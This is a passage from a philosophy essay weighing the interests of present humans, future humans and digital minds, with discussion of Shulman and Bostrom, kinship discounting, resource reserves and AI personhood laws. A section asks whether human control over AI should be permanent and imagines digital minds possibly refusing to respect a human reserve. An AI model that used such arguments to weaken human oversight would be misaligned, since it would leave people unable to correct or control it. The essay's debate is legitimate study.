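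One possible reason to favour humans is that we share a social life with them. Many people think we may do more for members of our own communities than for remote strangers. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this would not exclude digital minds who had become part of our communities as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. We might have closer ties to some of them than to humans on the other side of the world. The reply is even stronger for future humans, because someone born in 2400 will never work with us, talk to us or do us a favour, while a digital assistant might do all three every day.

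Shulman and Bostrom also say that digital minds may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so treating some of them differently need not be unfair discrimination. That is a reason to treat each kind according to its characteristics, but it doesn't justify favouring humans over digital minds that are very like us or have greater needs.

### What does loyalty add weight to?

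Partiality usually strengthens a claim that somebody already has. If your daughter and a stranger both need the last life jacket, each has a claim to it, and your daughter's may properly count for more with you. But on a narrow person-affecting view, later humans have no claim to be created. Nor can they complain of living at a welfare level of 20 when different people would otherwise have lived at 60. In these cases, partiality towards later humans makes no difference because they have no claim for it to strengthen.

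Loyalty can still make a difference once there are claims to compare. Presentism gives no reason to favour a newborn human over a digital mind that started running on the same day, but species partiality does. A presentist who accepts species partiality could count new humans and new digital minds as they come into existence, but give the humans more weight.

We can also prepare for claims that do not exist yet. Few would criticise a couple for saving for children they plan to have, even if other people could use the money just as well. A loyal government might likewise set aside resources for the humans of 2100. But the couple wrong nobody if they change their minds and have no children. If humans gradually stopped reproducing, the claims the government had prepared for would never arise, and loyalty to individuals would give nobody a reason to regret this.

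The aliens in Williams's example threaten people who already exist, so it is obvious who is on our side. Suppose instead that they offered everyone a long and comfortable life if nobody had any more children. There would be no victims to defend, so anyone who still thought accepting was disloyal would have to mean that it was disloyal to humanity, not to any particular human.

Loyalty to a kind makes sense. A football supporter can want the club to be playing in a hundred years, although none of its future players has been born. This loyalty doesn't give those players a claim to exist or require the club to have interests. Loyalty to humanity resembles concern for humanity's final value, except that outsiders need not share it, just as supporters of other clubs have no duty to want this one to survive. It could therefore give a human a reason to want there to be later humans, and it is one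 of the few such reasons that digital successors would not satisfy.

Loyalty to humanity seems optional, which weakens the argument based on it. We may think that supporters are entitled to love their club without thinking that everyone in the town has to. If loyalty to humanity is permissible in the same way, people who have it may act on it with their own time and money. But it would not show that people who prefer digital minds are doing anything wrong, or that a government should make them contribute. To establish a duty, one would have to argue that being human is more like being a parent than like supporting a club.

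### Does loyalty weaken over generations?

Mogensen asks whether partiality could justify caring less about people the further they are in the future. Economists who evaluate long-term projects often use the Ramsey formula, *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the growth of consumption, *η* measures how much we dislike inequality of consumption between times, and *δ* is the rate at which we discount future welfare merely because it comes later. Many philosophers think *δ* should be zero, because people's moral status doesn't depend on when they live.

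Mogensen defends a positive *δ* by appealing to what he calls *discounting for kinship*. We may be strongly partial to the next generation because they are our children, nephews and nieces. We may also be partial to our grandchildren, but less so, and the bond weakens further with each generation.

Mogensen accepts Parfit's earlier point that this has a limit. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so as it fades, our concern for our descendants should fall towards what we owe strangers, but never below it. If we treated distant descendants no worse than strangers, but discounted people 500 years from now as heavily as a constant annual rate of 1.5 per cent would, a gain to one of our living relatives would count for as much as the same gain to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would require "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

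The earlier example can show how much this protects later humans. In it, creating 20 billion digital minds takes 40 points from each of 10 billion later humans. Their loss is 400 billion points, and the digital minds have 800 billion. We assume a wide person-affecting view, on which all of these lives count. A digital mind counts as a stranger, with a weight of 1. Our children's generation gets an extra weight of 4 for kinship, and the extra halves with each generation after that. The table shows how the result depends on which generation bears the loss.

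| Which humans bear the loss | Weight of each point | Weighted loss, billions | Gain to digital minds, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our children | 5 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Our grandchildren | 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Our great-grandchildren | 2 | 800 | 800 |
| The tenth generation | 1.008 | 403 | 800 |

The extra weight we give our kin would rule out creating the digital minds at the expense of our children or grandchildren. If our great-grandchildren bore the loss, creating the digital minds would be as good as not creating them, and if later generations bore it, creating them would be clearly better. Giving kin more weight would move the break-even point only a few generations later, and doubling the number of digital minds would move it earlier.

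A person's kinship covers only their own relatives, but Mogensen argues that humanity as a whole may be partial to a wider group. Suppose three people are drowning: one parent's child, another parent's child, and a stranger. Together, the parents can save two of them. Neither parent has a special reason to save the other's child rather than the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Mogensen suggests that, likewise, when all present people act together, as they might on climate change, they can be partial to the whole next generation.

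This supports favouring humans for a while, since it covers children all over the world. But Mogensen counts as kinship any relationship that people recognise as making someone family, whether or not it is biological, so if many people came to regard digital minds as their children, collective partiality could extend to them too. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that our concern for well-being should decline the further in the future it lies, partly because of special duties and the contingency of who will exist. Neither argument gives much reason to favour humans of the far future.

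Defenders of species partiality could reply that, unlike kinship, being human does not weaken with distance. Someone born 10,000 years from now may be just as human as your daughter. But then the defenders can't support their loyalty to the species by comparing it with love for family or community, since those ties do weaken with distance. They would have to say that species membership matters by itself, which is the version of their view most open to the comparison with racism.

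### Loyalty to those who resemble us

Barnett's opponent preferred human successors because they are more likely to share our values. A similar argument is that later humans inherit our agreements. They are born into countries with treaties, constitutions and public debts, and most grow up accepting obligations they never chose. We might reasonably prefer successors who will keep our promises and pursue our aims.

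This is a fragile reason to be loyal to humans in particular. A European of 1526 would have been appalled by the religious and political opinions of many Europeans today, and 500 more years could change our descendants just as much. Handfield considers a future generation whose practices we would find so hateful that we would rather have no successors, though he thinks such a sharp break is unlikely. If shared values are what matter, we should prefer digital minds who share our values to humans who don't. Agreements are also a fragile reason to favour humans, since courts and parliaments could bind digital citizens too, and a designer might be able to make a digital mind more reliable than any parent can make a child.

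Someone could instead base concern on overall resemblance, including memories, character and ways of thinking as well as values. This would often favour later humans, because humans have more in common with one another than with most possible minds. But resemblance comes in degrees, and a digital mind could resemble a particular person more than a later human does. A digital copy of a living novelist would remember her childhood, share her sense of humour and want to finish her novel, while her great-great-grandchild might speak a language she never learned and find her books unreadable. If she cared about others only in proportion to how much they were like her, she would care more about the copy.

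## Which policies favouring future humans are supported

A government that wanted to favour humans over digital minds must decide which humans to favour and for how long. It could set resources aside for the people alive on a given date, or for biological humans forever. It could also cap the number of digital minds so that later humans keep a larger share, prefer creating humans to creating digital minds, or reserve political power for humans permanently. The table shows how much each ground examined so far supports each policy. The first column covers present people's interests, such as income and safety, except for their wishes about who comes after them, which count under attachment.

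| Policy | Present people's interests | Value of humanity | Attachment | Partiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve for people alive on a given date | Strong support | Little | Some, if they can leave their shares to heirs | Adds weight to their claims |
| Permanent reserve for biological humans | Only while present people live | Support, up to what a secure and flourishing community needs | Support for a few generations | Support, for those loyal to the species |
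| Cap on digital minds to protect later humans' share | None, unless present people face the same shortage | Only if numbers threaten humanity | Support for a few generations | Some, once later humans have claims |
| Preference for creating humans | None | Only if humanity becomes small | Support for people who want children | Little, except as loyalty to the species |
| Permanent human-only political control | Only while sharing power would be dangerous | Only if survival depends on it | Support for human self-government | Some, but hard to distinguish from supremacism |

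### A reserve for people alive on a given date

Suppose the country with the dam passes a law that sets aside a tenth of its electricity for everyone alive on 1 January 2030. Each of them gets an equal share for life, however many digital minds come into existence later. Present people's interests support this law well, because the citizens exist when it passes and the digital minds don't. The burden on digital minds also shrinks as citizens die and their shares lapse. If the citizens' ages range evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80, half of the shares will have lapsed by 2070.

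But a presentist who reconsidered the reserve in 2050 would have to count the digital minds too, and might find that its electricity would do far more good in the computing centre. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment, for example when we have a promise to keep. The government could say that it made a promise to the people of 2030. This defence suits a reserve for living people particularly well, because they can rely on a promise and hold the government to it, whereas nobody can make a promise to a person who has not been conceived.

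On the size of the reserve, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humans, and say the case for each is weaker than for the one before. They suggest that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe if no aliens have a claim to them, and that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of everything, such as 10 per cent. For 8 billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008 per cent, and 10 per cent is 12,500 times as much. It is hard to think of anything 8 billion people could want for their own use that would take a tenth of the accessible universe. The larger figure makes more sense if they also want a say in what happens to the rest.

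The reserve could be against present people's own interests. If digital minds would make everyone much richer, and the reserve would delay their creation by ten years, the citizens might lose more from the delay than they gained from the electricity.

Parents would also dislike a law that gave nothing to a child conceived in 2031. The country could respect their attachment to their children by letting people leave their shares to others. But some people would leave their shares to digital companions, as some now leave money to animal shelters. Forbidding this would protect later humans, but it would override the wishes of the people the reserve was meant to serve.

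### A reserve that outlasts its first beneficiaries

A permanent reserve would instead give a share to every biological human at birth. Within a few decades, most of its beneficiaries would be people the original argument did not cover.

Suppose a worldwide scheme starts with 8 billion people, whose remaining years are spread evenly between 0 and 80 and average 40. About 130 million babies are born each year, roughly as many as now, which adds up to 5.2 billion over 40 years. About 100 million of these were already in the womb when the scheme began, which leaves 5.1 billion later humans. The table leaves out the babies already in the womb and assumes that everyone born after the start lives to 80.

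| Years after the start | Original people still alive, billions | Later humans, billions | Later humans' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 40 | 4 | 5.1 | 56% |
| 60 | 2 | 7.7 | 79% |
| 80 | 0 | 10.3 | 100% |

Later humans become the majority after about 35 years. If the scheme pays everyone the same amount each year, the original people get about a third of the total over the first century and only 3 per cent over the first thousand years.

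Much longer lives would change this, and Bostrom and Shulman include extreme longevity among the things advanced AI could give humans. Suppose everyone, including those born later, could expect to live another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model of a successful launch. After 500 years, about 5.6 billion of the original people would still be alive, so a presentist could support a reserve that lasted for centuries. But if there were still 130 million births a year, later humans would become the majority after about 60 years, only 25 years later than before. The original people would remain the majority for long only if births fell too. With 13 million births a year, they would remain the majority for about 510 years.

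A permanent reserve therefore needs a reason that covers people not yet conceived. Humanity's final value is one such reason, but it supports a reserve for a community, not a share for each newborn. Frick observed that we can want a valuable thing to last without wanting more of it. So the reserve need not grow with the population. Attachment to children and grandchildren supports a more generous reserve for a few generations. Loyalty to the species could support one for longer, at least among people who feel it.

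Shulman and Bostrom compare privileges for humans with the protection we give to minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Looking after the elderly helps particular people who need it, which makes it a good model for a reserve for the living. Protecting white rhinos is much closer to a permanent reserve for humans, because the aim is for rhinos to exist, whichever ones they turn out to be. But people who protect rhinos aim for enough land to support a healthy herd, and don't usually think that rhinos should have a fixed fraction of Africa forever.

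The reserve would also have to survive among digital minds who might outnumber and outthink the people it protected. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement. They worry that there may be something wrong with designing minds to consent, since many people would object to engineering a child's character before birth. But they see two differences. A digital mind's builder has to give it some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. It might also be possible to keep the desire to uphold the arrangement from conflicting with the mind's other wishes, whereas an engineered desire might conflict with a human's.

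These replies are more convincing if the digital minds give up very little. A mind we designed to accept poverty for the sake of humans would have serious grounds for complaint, even if it never complained.

### The 99.99 per cent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans could do extremely well with a tiny share of a much richer world. They compare three policies:

- A gives all resources to humans.
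- B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

A total utilitarian likes B best, but thinks C is about 99.99 per cent as good. From an ordinary human point of view, A is best, but C may be more than 90 per cent as good, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even 0.01 per cent of it would far exceed what humans have now.

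The total utilitarian's score is almost proportional to the super-beneficiaries' resources, since each unit can support the same amount of well-being. The human score rises more slowly than resources, because most people gain less from a second house than from a first. How well C does by human standards depends on how quickly these gains shrink. Suppose the total is ten trillion times today's wealth. If each tenfold increase is worth the same to humans, A gives them thirteen and C gives them nine, so C is only 69 per cent as good. If humans gain almost nothing from having more than a million times their present wealth, C gives them nearly everything A could. The 90 per cent figure is therefore plausible if human wants can be more or less satisfied, but not guaranteed.

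Both sides might agree to C in advance. Suppose that without an agreement there is an even chance of A or B, and that each side thinks the other's favourite policy is worthless. Each can expect to get half of what it wants. With C, the total utilitarian gets 99.99 per cent and the humans get 90 per cent. Humans should reject C only if they think they have more than a 90 per cent chance of getting everything without it.

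But C doesn't specify which humans receive the 0.01 per cent. The share could belong to the people alive when the two sides make the agreement and pass to digital minds as those people die, or it could belong to biological humans for as long as any exist. Present people might be almost equally happy with either version, since the share is so large that they would still be rich after sharing it with billions of others. Someone who values humanity for its own sake would much prefer the permanent version.

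Bostrom and Shulman repeat the compromise in their later work, but their phrase "incumbent humanity" could refer to the people alive at the time or to the species that was there first. They even suggest that past generations may deserve more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, because we might benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes. If each person received the suggested quadrillionth of all resources, 0.01 per cent of those resources would be enough for 100 billion people. If nobody died and parents went on having 130 million babies a year, the population would take about 700 years to reach that number.

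The best argument for making humanity's share permanent is that C requires only a small sacrifice. A weak reason can justify a small sacrifice, so a total utilitarian who thinks there is only a modest chance that humanity has final value could still agree to C. However, the sacrifice is small only as a proportion of the resources. On Bostrom's old estimate of 10³⁸ possible lives per century, 0.01 per cent of the resources could support 10³⁴ lives. Someone who is certain that only total welfare matters would accept C only to avoid conflict or a worse outcome, so they would have no reason to keep to it once the danger had passed.

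### Capping the number of digital minds

Even if humans have a reserve, a growing digital population could compete with them for everything outside it. Suppose a fixed budget pays an equal basic income to 8 billion humans and to every member of a digital population that starts at one million and doubles every year. After 13 years each human gets about half as much as at the start, and after 20 years less than a hundredth. Shulman and Bostrom warn that equal payments would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Spending the money wherever it did the most good would not protect humans either, because the sum that buys a human one day of life could buy a digital mind a year.

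Present people's interests support a cap only if this would happen in their lifetimes. Otherwise, a narrow person-affecting view gives no reason for a cap. It also gives no reason against one, because minds that never come into existence have no complaint. People who want a cap for some other reason still have to answer totalists and defenders of the wide view, who count the good lives a cap would prevent as a reason against it.

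A rule about reproduction might protect the budget without favouring either group. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. We would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. If we would accept such rules for humans who could reproduce this fast, it seems fair to apply them to digital minds who can.

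A bond requiring the creators of each digital mind to provide for it in full would protect basic income better than a cap. Humans would then receive the same payment with 8 trillion digital minds as with 8 million. The digital minds would benefit too. Bostrom and Shulman want governments to regulate AI reproduction partly because firms and states might otherwise create minds without making sure their lives were good enough.

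Well-funded digital minds could bid up the price of land and electricity until a human's income bought too little of either. A cap on their number could address this where a bond could not, but a reserve of land and electricity for humans would solve the problem more directly. A cap seems justified mainly when the number of minds is itself a danger, for example because they could overwhelm the institutions that protect the reserve.

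### Choosing whom to create

Suppose a government has money left over after meeting everyone's needs, and can spend it on creating either more humans or more digital minds. Narrow person-affecting views don't favour either group, and there is no existing claim for partiality to strengthen. If the fact that a life would be good is a reason to create it, the government should choose whichever group would have more well-being for the money, which would usually be the digital minds.

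Present people's wish for children is a better reason to spend some of the money on births. It supports fertility treatment, parental leave and affordable housing for families. But it gives the government no reason to press for more births than people want or to stop others from creating digital minds.

Humanity's final value would be a strong reason to encourage births only if the population were becoming dangerously small. If women everywhere had about 1.5 children on average, each generation would be 70 per cent as large as the one before. A population of 8 billion would then take about 19 generations, or more than 550 years, to fall to 10 million, so many later governments would also have time to prevent the danger. A government might still have reason to act now if it expected low birth rates to be very hard to reverse.

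Bostrom and Shulman suggest preferring to create minds whose wishes, taken together, don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population or of other minds that will exist. This test doesn't depend on species. It might often favour human children, who tend to want a world their parents would recognise. But it would favour digital minds who wanted to do mathematics over humans whose parents would raise them to conquer their neighbours.

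They also propose a *principle of substrate non-discrimination*, which says that two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. A preference for creating humans need not violate this principle, because a couple can want a human baby without thinking that a digital child would matter less. A government would violate it by favouring the creation of humans on the grounds that human lives count for more.

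### Permanent human control

In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must "always" retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, explains this by the danger of AI that improves itself in ways people can't understand or be sure of controlling, though "always" might suggest a permanent privilege for the species. It calls for four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham added that elected governments should shape the future of AI.

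People alive now have good reason to want these policies. Whoever is alive later would benefit too, but the case for the policies does not depend on giving the human species priority. The policies also do not imply that a trustworthy digital mind with interests of its own should never have a vote. Safety is a strong reason to keep AI systems out of power while nobody can tell which of them are trustworthy. Reliable tests would weaken that reason, but a permanent ban would still apply.

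The ease of copying is another reason to keep political power in human hands. Alexander and Caviola note in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) that a single company could create huge numbers of digital voters, but they think a ban on AI voting would deal with this better than a ban on every kind of legal status. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. If a woman made 999 copies of herself, she and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote. This would stop people from buying elections by making copies, whether human or digital. But it would not give a vote to digital minds made by a company, because a company has no vote to share.

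Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting AI almost any rights would start a slide towards disempowering humans. They want natural persons to control AI systems, and they recommend building systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. A presentist might support this last recommendation because it avoids creating minds with claims against present people. But Hoel and Aguirre base natural personhood on the right kind of lasting, unified consciousness. They doubt that current AI has it, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness altogether. If somebody built a digital mind with that kind of consciousness, Hoel and Aguirre's concern about losing control would still apply, but they could no longer say that the mind lacked what personhood requires.

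Some people may want to live under laws made by humans. This is a reasonable wish for their own community, but a much weaker reason for ruling over others. In the example with the doubling population, humans would make up less than 1 per cent of everyone after 20 years. They could govern themselves and their reserve, and let digital minds govern the rest. Their attachment to self-government can justify little more than this. The arrangement would fail if the digital minds refused to respect the reserve, so present people might still insist on a veto over decisions that threatened it.

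Permanent human-only control would also restrict the people it was meant to protect. Humans born in 2400 might have digital friends and colleagues and want to share power with them. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific, permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. A rule that later humans could repeal would still let them keep control if they wanted it.

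### Whom existing laws and declarations protect

Governments have made commitments that seem to go beyond people alive now. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) describes future generations as those "that do not yet exist" and who will inherit the planet. Its signatories pledged to protect these generations' needs and interests, including through peace, good health and a clean environment. A strict presentist could not make this pledge for the sake of those generations.

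The declaration is closest to the idea that we should make life good for whoever comes next. It asks states to respond to demographic trends, including declining birth rates, but it doesn't promise to keep the human species going or say whose interests should have priority if those of present and future generations conflict. Read literally, its definition of future generations could include digital minds, but its references to human rights and families make it fairly clear that the drafters meant humans.

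American laws against AI personhood refer to the species directly. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* and forbids public bodies from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, animals, plants and rivers, among other things. This definition would include a human born in 2200 and exclude every digital mind. Alexander and Caviola report that Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee have also enacted such bans, and that lawmakers have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

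Many of these lawmakers had aims that don't require giving humans priority as a species. In Idaho, which passed the first ban in 2022, the public debate was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights. In Washington State, a lawmaker proposed a ban three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

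Other sponsors want to stop people from blaming machines for their own actions. One aim of a Kentucky proposal is to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or running companies. It would also make users liable for harm their systems cause (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The liability rule could work without the other restrictions. Alexander and Caviola report an argument that letting advanced AI systems own property could even make it easier to hold them accountable, because courts could then take that property away.

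Some bill sponsors appeal to what is special about humans. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) quotes sponsors on human dignity, "God-created life" and rights that belong to humans. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the Ohio bill's sponsor says that humans differ fundamentally from machines because they are in the image of God. This religious reason covers later humans, since each would bear the same image whoever their parents turned out to be. But it supports a difference in status, and a government couldn't use it to decide how to divide electricity or land. It also has little force for people who don't share the belief.

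The Regulatory Review criticises these laws and bills for having no end date and no provision for a scientific review. It suggests that they could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or a finding by a body such as the National Academies could trigger a review. The UN declaration already provides for a review during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Present people would lose little from an end date, because they could renew the law for as long as they wanted its protection. An end date would also let humans not yet born decide whether they still needed the law.
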